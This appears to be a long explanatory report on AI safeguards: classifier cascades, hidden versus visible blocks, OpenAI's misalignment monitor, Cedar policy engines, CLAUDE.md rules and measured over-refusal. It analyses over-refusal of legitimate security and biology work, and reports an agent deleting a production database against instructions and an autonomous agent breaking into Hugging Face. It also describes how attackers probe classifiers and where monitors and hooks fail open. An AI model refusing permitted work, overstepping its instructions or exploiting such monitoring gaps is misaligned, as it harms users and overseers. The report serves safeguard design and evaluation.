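On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. The company revised the system card on June 11. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, because the restriction remained. Willison welcomed the change but said dropping the whole category would have been much better.

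### What a visible block tells an attacker

Anthropic was right that a visible block gives an attacker information. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 2% chance of getting past a classifier. An attacker needs 50 tries on average and, if blocks are visible, can see which try succeeded. If the system instead weakens answers without saying so, the attacker gets 50 plausible replies and has to test them to find the one that wasn't weakened.

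Hiding a safeguard works best when replies are hard to test. An attacker who wants working exploit code can often run it to check, while someone who wants a better way to train a large model may need days of costly computing to learn whether the advice was sound. However, honest users also have to take hard-to-test replies on trust.

OpenAI hired four private organizations to attack the safeguards of its GPT-6 Astra model and told them which stage of the system had blocked each attempt. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this feedback let the testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. They still found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

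Telling users about a block also helps the provider, because they can report mistakes. Anthropic asks for such reports so that it can narrow its classifiers. If the system quietly weakens an answer instead, users don't know there is anything to report, and the provider has to find false positives without their reports. For the same reason, outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives.

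A provider can compromise by revealing the topic of a blocked request but not the score or the words that caused the block. Anthropic's API does roughly this. It names one of five categories, or none if the refusal doesn't fit any of them, and adds a short explanation.

Charging for failed attempts is another way to discourage probing. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifiers refused before any output. It now charges for them if they involve biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals are still free. The charge is small for short prompts. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 1,000 refused prompts of 1,000 tokens each cost $8, while 1,000 prompts of 100,000 tokens each cost $800. Refused requests also count against the customer's rate limit, which slows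 anyone who sends many of them.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model's training is one layer of protection, and Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added or extended several layers outside the model.

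The oldest of these is a cascade that OpenAI used with GPT-5.5. A fast topic filter first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It doesn't assess harm, so it may send a question about how a vaccine works to the second stage. There, a reasoning monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard classifies the reply using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. The monitor also blocks some dual-use help that the model's training allows, such as help with large-scale automated searches for software flaws when the user doesn't have special access.

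For Astra, the first stage combines an updated version of the earlier filter with classifiers that read the model's activations. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the reasoning monitor. If two filters each missed 10% of relevant messages, and their misses were independent, only 1% would get past both. Combining filters that make similar mistakes would help less. Each added filter also sends more harmless messages to the reasoning monitor, which uses more compute than the first stage.

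OpenAI introduced another use of activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 and kept it for Astra in higher-risk cases. If the classifier detects that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or resumes it. If the classifier raised a false alarm and the check clears the content, the user still gets the reply after a delay.

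With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also let users decide whether to use a fallback model. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. To reduce disruption for harmless users, ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, let them easily retry a prompt on a less capable model.

### Stricter treatment for some accounts

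Some attacks become visible only over many conversations, because each step looks acceptable alone. OpenAI therefore also assesses accounts. When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems review it more closely, and sometimes people do too. The company can then add monitoring, block more requests, invite the user to apply for special access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that serve many people through the API can attach an identifier for each end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application.

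OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it judges to be higher risk. It trained the model to apply either boundary, and the stricter one rules out most dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard policy allows. Although the decision to switch happens outside the model, this differs from adding a classifier because the model still applies the boundary in the text it samples. The variation described earlier can therefore still occur.

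OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool because it can catch defenders whose work resembles an attack. The stricter boundary can affect these defenders' later requests as well as the ones that caused the flag.

### Pausing a task that has gone wrong

The safeguards above are mainly for users who want to do harm. Astra also has a misalignment monitor, which looks for cases where the model itself acts outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation. What it can do depends on how the user reaches the model:

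| Access | Response to a serious flag |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Can pause or end the task; the user may be able to review the actions and resume |
| Responses API, connected conversation | Can stop the task; the developer may be unable to resume it |
| Responses API, separate requests with no stored link | Can send an alert, but cannot pause automatically |
| Chat Completions API | No misalignment monitoring |

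OpenAI excludes the Chat Completions API because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time through it. The third row shows that a safeguard can depend on ordinary software design. If requests are not linked, the monitor cannot follow the whole task, and there is no continuing conversation to pause.

Asking the user makes sense for this kind of flag because the user is usually the person at risk and knows what they asked for. It would do little against suspected misuse, because an attacker would just confirm. The monitor is asynchronous, so a harmful action can happen before the pause. False alarms are also possible, and OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

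### Wider access through Daybreak

OpenAI runs a program called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems. In August 2026, the company gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after many had complained of frequent refusals, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organizations, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

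A level of access called Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards for authorized defensive work. OpenAI measured how many tasks each model completed with and without it:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defenses | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

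Both models reached 100% at finding, analyzing and patching flaws with Daybreak Blue. The figures show how much of the standard product's weakness at these tasks comes from its safeguards. Daybreak Blue is still restricted, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. The program still includes monitoring and blocks the highest-risk help.

Vetting moves some of the risk to the accounts. An attacker who takes over a defender's account gets the defender's permissions, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. Individual members therefore must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

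### Current defaults

Fable 5.2 keeps the fallback design of Fable 5, but the model that answers now depends on the topic:

| Flagged topic | Default in Claude apps | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no fallback | Yes |

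In the API, all four lead to a refusal unless the developer has set up fallback. The last leads to a refusal even with fallback if the developer uses Anthropic's recommended settings. The 30-day storage rule also remains the default. Anthropic plans an alternative for businesses, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the storage requirement.

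The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes OpenAI's defaults as of September. They are a reasonable starting point for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the details may differ because OpenAI adjusts its thresholds and account rules over time. Google's published work on activation probes explains how a cascade can detect cyber misuse, but does not establish whether Gemini 4 refuses, switches models or only records the request after a flag.

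## Fixed rules on what an agent may do

Fixed policy checks, such as the earlier rule that a coding assistant may edit files only inside one project folder, run outside the model's context. A persuasive message in the prompt therefore can't change the rule, although it can change which actions the model proposes.

Companies often keep such rules in a policy engine, a program that receives a description of an action and returns whether the rules allow it. Cedar is an open-source language for writing these rules, released by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar rules. Since the rules are separate from the agent's code, a security team can change them without modifying the agent.

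### One email through a policy engine

Suppose an office assistant proposes to email a sales forecast to an address outside the company. Before the email software acts, the system describes the proposal to the policy engine. According to Cedar's documentation, every request has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who wants to act | The office assistant |
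| Action | What it wants to do | Send an email |
| Resource | What it wants to act on | The forecast file, labeled "confidential" |
| Context | Other relevant facts | The recipient's domain, elsewhere.com |

The company lets the assistant email files, but nobody may email a confidential file to an outside address. In Cedar, that takes two rules:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
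  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.label == "confidential" &&
  context.recipientDomain != "ourcompany.com"
};
```

Both rules match the request. A matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, so the engine denies the email. It also reports which rule caused the denial. The system can pass this to the assistant, which might then ask the user what to do. If no rule matches, the engine denies the request by default.

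| Proposed action | "Permit" rule | "Forbid" rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the confidential file to an outsider | Matches | Matches | Deny |
| Email the confidential file to a colleague | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| Email a public file to an outsider | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| Delete the file | Does not match | Does not match | Deny |

*Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, explains that the engine always finishes and always gives the same verdict for the same request, data and rules. The outcome for the user can still vary because the model samples its tool calls. The assistant might attach the forecast in one run and paste the figures into the message in another, where a rule about file labels would not catch them.

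### When the check itself fails

If someone saved the forecast without a label, the condition in the "forbid" rule refers to a label that doesn't exist, which causes an error. Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, so only the "permit" rule remains and the engine allows the email. Only errors in "forbid" rules can let an action through this way, since skipping a "permit" rule can at most block one.

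Cedar's designers chose this behavior because if the engine denied every request whenever a rule failed, one faulty rule could shut down a working application. The engine reports errors along with its decision, so a cautious company can treat any error as a denial. The company can also rewrite the policy to permit emails to outsiders only if the file has the label "public". A request to email an unlabeled file to an outsider would then match no "permit" rule, and the engine would deny it. Cedar also offers a validator that compares rules with a schema, a list of the fields that requests can contain. If the schema marks the label as optional, the validator catches any rule that reads the label without first checking that it exists.

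If the engine crashes or can't be reached, the surrounding software needs a rule for whether the action goes ahead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers add checking scripts called hooks. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can block an action by ending with exit code 2, but the action goes ahead after any other error code. Many programs end with code 1 when they crash, so a broken hook may let everything through. A guide at claude.nagdy.me describes a newer setting that makes a failed hook block the action.

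### Spending limits

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a company that limits refunds to "$500 or less". The Cedar rule printed below that requirement allows only amounts under $500, so the engine would deny every refund of exactly $500. Cedar's developers have proved properties of a formal model of the engine and automatically test the real engine against that model. The proofs and tests give confidence that the engine applies a rule as written, but they don't check whether the rule matches what the company meant.

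A standard Cedar rule also checks only the current request, so it would allow ten $400 refunds totaling $4,000. AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier tool calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A Dogwood rule can keep a running total under a limit, or allow a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour.

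According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each history that these rules check covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. Starting a new session starts a new count, so a limit of $500 per session allows $5,000 over ten sessions. A company that needs a daily limit has to keep the total somewhere that all sessions share, such as its payment system.

### Turning written instructions into rules

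Most companies have their policies in ordinary prose, and translating them into formal rules by hand takes time. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system from Sondera that automates the translation. The software first builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions and the company's policy documents.

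Two "critics" check each draft. The hard critic consists of Cedar's own tools, which reject rules that have invalid syntax, refer to fields that don't exist, contradict each other or have no effect. The soft critic is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checks whether the rules match the meaning of the instructions. The drafting model revises the rules until they pass both. Language models sample text at two stages of this process, so the same document could produce different rules on different runs. People can read the rules before they are put into use, and the engine then applies them without a model.

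The team tested the system on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated medical records system. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, had used language models to write an 88-rule policy for it and had coded checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the same policy, added some constraints from Hong's code, and replayed recordings of agents through the engine. These are the results for recordings without Hong's checks:

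| Recorded tasks | Blocked, all runs | Blocked, runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 173 of 300 (58%) | 79 of 84 (94%) |
| Attempts to provoke a violation | 41 of 50 (82%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues present the high block rates as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded checks do. However, the ordinary tasks were not designed to provoke violations. Rules that block 94% of ordinary changes would probably block nearly all malicious ones too, so the 100% block rate is little evidence that the rules can distinguish between them. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. A live agent could respond to the denial by asking for confirmation and trying again, but a recorded one can't. The study did not measure how many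 tasks agents could finish under the rules.

The generated policy also begins with a rule that permits every action, which reverses Cedar's default. The engine then blocks only what another rule forbids, so it would allow a harmful action that no rule forbids. The team left out parts of the original policy, including the parts on clinical reasoning and refusing misuse, because enforcing them would require a classifier.

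Some of the remaining rules depend on inputs that are less reliable than the rules. One denies a prescription until the user has confirmed a check for allergies. The engine reads this from a true-or-false field, which other software sets by searching the user's earlier messages for words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none". A message like "none of these dates work" could count as confirmation. Another rule allows access to patient data only if the stated purpose is "patient care", but the agent fills in the purpose itself.

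The main difficulty in field tests was that rules got in the way of people's work. Mondl and colleagues report a tendency to write overly strict policies in high-stakes settings, and say that developers may respond by turning off the protection entirely. In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a Claude Code user describes spending a week on more than 80 detailed permission patterns. The agent still kept asking for approval of chained commands, so the user replaced the patterns with one broad permission.

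### Keyword and string lists

The simplest fixed check searches text for particular strings. An example hook in Anthropic's documentation blocks any command that contains "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. A search like this would also block a command that only searches a manual for "rm -rf".

Such mistakes are much older than language models. In 1996, AOL's obscenity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word.

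In a recent case, an early version of Mondl and colleagues' medical rules denied any order with the priority "stat" (immediately), even if the user had asked for it. This contradicted the written policy, which allowed urgent orders at the user's request. The replacement rule permits them if the user's messages contain phrases such as "rush" or "right away". But it matches "stat" and "asap" in both lower case and capitals, and "urgent" only in lower case. Cedar's string matching is case-sensitive, so an order marked "URGENT" would get past this rule.

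Structured data often allows a better check than matching strings. An early version of the medical rules tried to prevent agents from retrieving too many records at once by listing specific numbers as strings, so it missed requests for 75 or 1,000 records. The final version treats the value as a number and denies any request for more than 50.

### Security rules in CLAUDE.md files

Developers often give Claude Code instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads as part of its prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, these instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Claude Code enforces separate permission rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval first.

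Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied how many written security rules have a built-in control that covers the whole rule without extra code. A permission rule can cover "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command, but "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no such control because none of the built-in ones can check the content of a commit for secrets.

The study collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 passages with words such as "must" or "never". Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then independently labeled a sample of 180 passages and settled their disagreements. Their labels reduced the estimate to 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%.

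The reduction has two causes. The practitioners accepted only 35% of the model's matches, or about 50 of the 144. The model had also missed about a third of the security rules. Correcting for these misses, and for some passages it had wrongly included, raises the number of rules from 870 to about 1,160. Dividing the unrounded figures gives 4.4%.

Most of the rejected matches covered only part of a rule. For example, Claude Code can block the command that publishes a software package, or ask for approval every time. But it can't enforce an instruction to publish "only when cutting a release", because it can't detect whether the developer is making one. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Under a looser standard, where a control only had to be able to target the right command, file or website, one practitioner's labels gave 14.3%.

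A rule without a built-in control may still be protected by other means, such as a hook or a scanner that checks code before publication. The study did not look for these. It also found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the repositories were small and recent. Still, Yan points out that a CLAUDE.md file does not show which rules the software enforces and which depend on the model, and suggests that coding tools show this next to each rule.

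### Which rules software can enforce

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies by how precisely people can state them and how reliably a system enforces them. A list of forbidden words is precise enough for software to enforce exactly, but "prevent hateful speech" is vague, so a model has to judge each case. Baracaldo recommends exact enforcement for any policy that can be stated exactly and model-based enforcement for the rest.

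This argument is mainly against what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, which means writing a precise rule into the prompt and relying on the model to follow it. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. It could not have done so if its account had lacked permission to delete data.

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and the medical records agent, and judged that software could enforce 93 of them (74%) exactly. All but five of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The team then ran the agents with and without such checks, in both cases with the full policy in their prompts.

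| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations of the coded rules fell to zero by design. The agents also completed at least as many tasks, though only the improvements for the in-car and medical agents were statistically significant. This is probably because denials came with an explanation, so the agent could correct its mistake instead of finishing with a wrong result. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) found a similar benefit in programming tasks, where software checked a small model's code and returned the errors so the model could try again. Success rates rose by up to 66 percentage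 points for models that could follow instructions well enough.

The figures of 74% and 4.4% measure different things. Hong and colleagues studied whether programmers could write a check for an agent with a narrow job and a few known tools, while Yan studied whether a general coding agent already had one. In Yan's data, Claude Sonnet 5 estimated that extra code could enforce another 51% of the security rules. Nobody verified that estimate, but it suggests that many rules lack a control because nobody has built one, rather than because the rules are too vague to enforce.

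Making a rule exact can also change what it requires. The airline agent's policy forbids it to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues point out that software could instead block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I'd like some money back for the delay" would get nothing despite asking explicitly. A company has to decide whether avoiding unwanted offers is worth refusing such requests.

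The following cases show what a check needs to know:

| Rule | Information needed | Can software enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $500 | The amount | Yes |
| No more than $500 in refunds per day | All earlier refunds that day | Yes, with a shared record |
| No confidential files to outsiders | The file's label and the recipient | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Publish only when making a release | What the developer intends | Only if someone records the intention |
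| Never write secrets to logs | Whether a piece of text is a secret | Only for secrets with a known format |
| Do not help with a weapon | What the text means and how someone could use it | No |

Even an exact rule covers only the actions it checks. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the agent can reach the same file through its file tools or through a command, and a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

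A rule such as "Do not help with a weapon" gives software no amount, label or address to check. A filter based on a list of dangerous substances would block students who ask how a poison affects the body, and would miss a request that describes a substance without naming it. Judging such requests requires a model, which will make some errors. But if an agent can also order laboratory supplies, ordinary software can compare each product code with a list of restricted items and deny any order that matches, regardless of the conversation. A classifier would still judge the text.

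## The cost of blocking harmless requests

When harmful requests are rare, most flags can be wrong, as in the earlier example, where 1% of requests were harmful. The table shows a more extreme case, in which a classifier with 95% recall screens a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
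| Harmless exchanges flagged | 500 | 3,800 |
| Precision | 16% | 2.4% |
| Flag rate | 0.06% | 0.39% |

These inputs are illustrative. The number of harmful exchanges and the recall are invented. The 0.05% and 0.38% come from refusal figures for Anthropic's two generations of Constitutional Classifiers, and those refusal figures are not false positive rates.

The share of exchanges a system flags limits its false positive rate but doesn't determine it. Suppose a system flags 500 of a million exchanges, or 0.05%. If 100 exchanges are harmful and the system catches 95 of them, the other 405 flags are wrong. The false positive rate is then about 0.04% and the precision is 19%. If 400 exchanges are harmful and the system catches 380, only 120 flags are wrong. The false positive rate is then about 0.01% and the precision is 76%. To find out which case applies, someone has to read the flagged exchanges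 and label them.

### Rates per exchange and per session

If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, a session of 50 exchanges has about a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.9995⁵⁰) of at least one wrong flag. The rate per session is therefore about 50 times the rate per exchange.

Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions, therefore fits very different rates per exchange. These are the rates at which exactly 5% of sessions would contain a flag:

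| Exchanges per session | Flag rate per exchange |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.10% |
| 200 | 0.03% |

If each session had 50 exchanges, Fable 5's safeguards would be at most about twice as strict as the earlier classifiers. Comparing the 5% directly with the earlier classifiers' 0.05% would make the safeguards look a hundred times as strict.

The formula also ignores that flags cluster by topic. If 4% of sessions were about biology, and the classifiers flagged all of those and nothing else, the average flag rate would be 4%, but biologists could hardly use the model. Fable 5 came close to this at launch. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

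### The safety margin

Many of these blocks were intentional. At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose, was larger than in any earlier launch.

Suppose, for illustration, that every harmful request scores at least 0.6 and that an attacker has found a disguise that lowers any score by 0.2. If the system blocks requests that score 0.6 or more, disguised harmful requests with true scores below 0.8 get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 creates a margin of 0.2, so the disguise only works for harmless requests. But the system then also blocks every undisguised harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Anthropic argues for the margin because a minor jailbreak lets an attacker reach requests within it but not the dangerous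 ones. After a bypass in June, a new classifier for Fable 5 also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Retraining can correct a classifier that misjudges a request, but the provider can eliminate blocks inside the margin only by moving the boundary or learning to draw it more precisely. Anthropic intends to block dual-use requests, so it does not count a blocked virology question as a false positive even if a vaccine developer asked it, although the developer probably would. Two people can therefore report different false positive rates from the same log.

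The provider can also change what it blocks for only one kind of work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that all users can look for vulnerabilities in source code. The system still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, where only the machine-readable version is available, because attackers do that more often. People who maintain a program normally have its source code, so this rule separates many defenders from attackers without identity checks.

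### The biology update of August 2026

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised document. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks.

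Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It cites captopril as an example of why harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate, because scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure from toxic components of snake venom.

The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, both wrong and intended. If there had been 1,000 fallbacks before the update, there would be 150 after it. The percentage alone isn't enough to determine how many of those 150 came from harmless requests, or how recall changed. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

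Tests of Fable 5.1, released in September, suggest how much professional work remained blocked. LatchBio ran the model 10,552 times on its biology benchmarks. The model refused all the long tasks and nearly all the tasks on biosecurity and therapeutics. On one therapeutics benchmark, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. It nearly always refused tasks on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity, and those refusals were intended. But it also refused analyses of how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug, where the danger is less clear. It never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish. Because the benchmarks mix dual-use and harmless work, LatchBio's refusal rates are not false positive rates.

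LatchBio also found that refusal rates depended on the agent program running the model. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% of the time in Pi. Opus 5, however, had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A company that tests its work in one program can't assume that the same requests will pass in another.

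Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started the analysis. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The user then loses the work in progress as well as the answer, unless a fallback model takes over.

### Who bears the cost

Security researchers complained within days of Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo found that asking for "secure code" was enough to get the weaker model. This penalizes programmers for requesting a good practice they could have left out.

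Suiche thought the trigger was probably a list of keywords. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* presents this as fact, but Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems trained on examples. Such a system can still give too much weight to certain words, and a user then sees the same result as with a keyword list. Suiche also accepted Anthropic's general approach, saying it was better to catch too many people at first and relax the safeguards later.

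In biology, Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling reported fallbacks while using Fable 5 in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The headline misstates Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, which covers flags on any message, not only “Hello”.

The most serious documented case is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's security team first tried to analyze the attacker's commands with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open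 model that it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events.

The attacker had no such obstacle. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* that the agent came from an internal OpenAI test, for which the company had switched off its production classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. This was unusual, but an ordinary criminal can get much the same freedom from an open model. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

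Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had programs for vetted defenders. A team has to apply before it needs access, though, and approval can take days.

Smaller companies face the same choice. In November, the engineer Herman Õunapuu asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was building. It fixed one flaw with a single line of code before the safeguards stopped the work. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), he objects that Anthropic's verification program requires an identity document, takes several business days and ends any exemption from data storage. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model. In his case and Hugging Face's, the block moved legitimate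 work to a model whose provider could not monitor it.

### Measured refusals of legitimate work

Complaints show that harmless requests get blocked, but not how often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the rate in a setting where every request was legitimate. It tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts collected from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The study measured refusals by the models themselves, which come from training, and not blocks by separate classifiers.

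The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rate was 43.8% for prompts about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analyzing malicious software and zero for analyzing logs. These rates include replies that gave only generic advice or told the student to consult a professional, so outright refusals were less common.

Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues call such vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but their figures imply that only about 5% of prompts contained it. Roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of prompts without these words. The two groups may also have differed in what the students were asking for.

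Students who said they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). Removing these statements reduced the rate to 13.7% on the same tasks. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them. Some of the drop could be chance, though. The paper describes rephrasing "refused prompts", and if the researchers retried only those, random sampling alone would have turned some refusals into answers.

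For Fable 5, the best measurements come from benchmark firms, which had to record how often another model answered. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the firm used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable 5 refused often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 93.2% with the fallback and 55.6% with refusals counted as failures.

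The two scores differ by 37.6 points, which is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Opus 4.8 may also have answered some refused questions incorrectly, but at most 6.8% of the total, since only 6.8% of all final answers were wrong. So the system blocked between 38% and 44% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered at least 84% of those correctly. Since these are exam questions, most of the blocks were probably unnecessary, and falling back to Opus 4.8 greatly reduced their effect on the score.

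Vals AI's overall index was nearly the same with the fallback (75.1%) as without it (74.9%), so a customer who read only that score would not have noticed the problem. Another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions.

Vals AI repeated the exercise with Fable 5.1 in September. Fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks on a benchmark called SRE Bench, and counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. On two legal benchmarks the score dropped by only about one point, which still shows that the classifiers also flagged work unrelated to biology and cybersecurity.

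Language can matter as much as profession. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 22.1% in English. If 95% of a service's harmless prompts were in English and 5% in Indic languages, the average would be 24.4%, which would hide the much higher rate for people writing in Indic languages.

### A guard that passed its benchmark

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a guard for detecting text about self-harm that did well in testing and badly in use. Its developers trained it on posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and used posts from a Reddit forum for teenagers as the harmless examples. They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and replies from a company's internal logs.

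The logs contained 89 real cases of self-harm. This number and the counts in the last two rows were calculated from the published rates.

| | Reddit test posts | Company logs | Company logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
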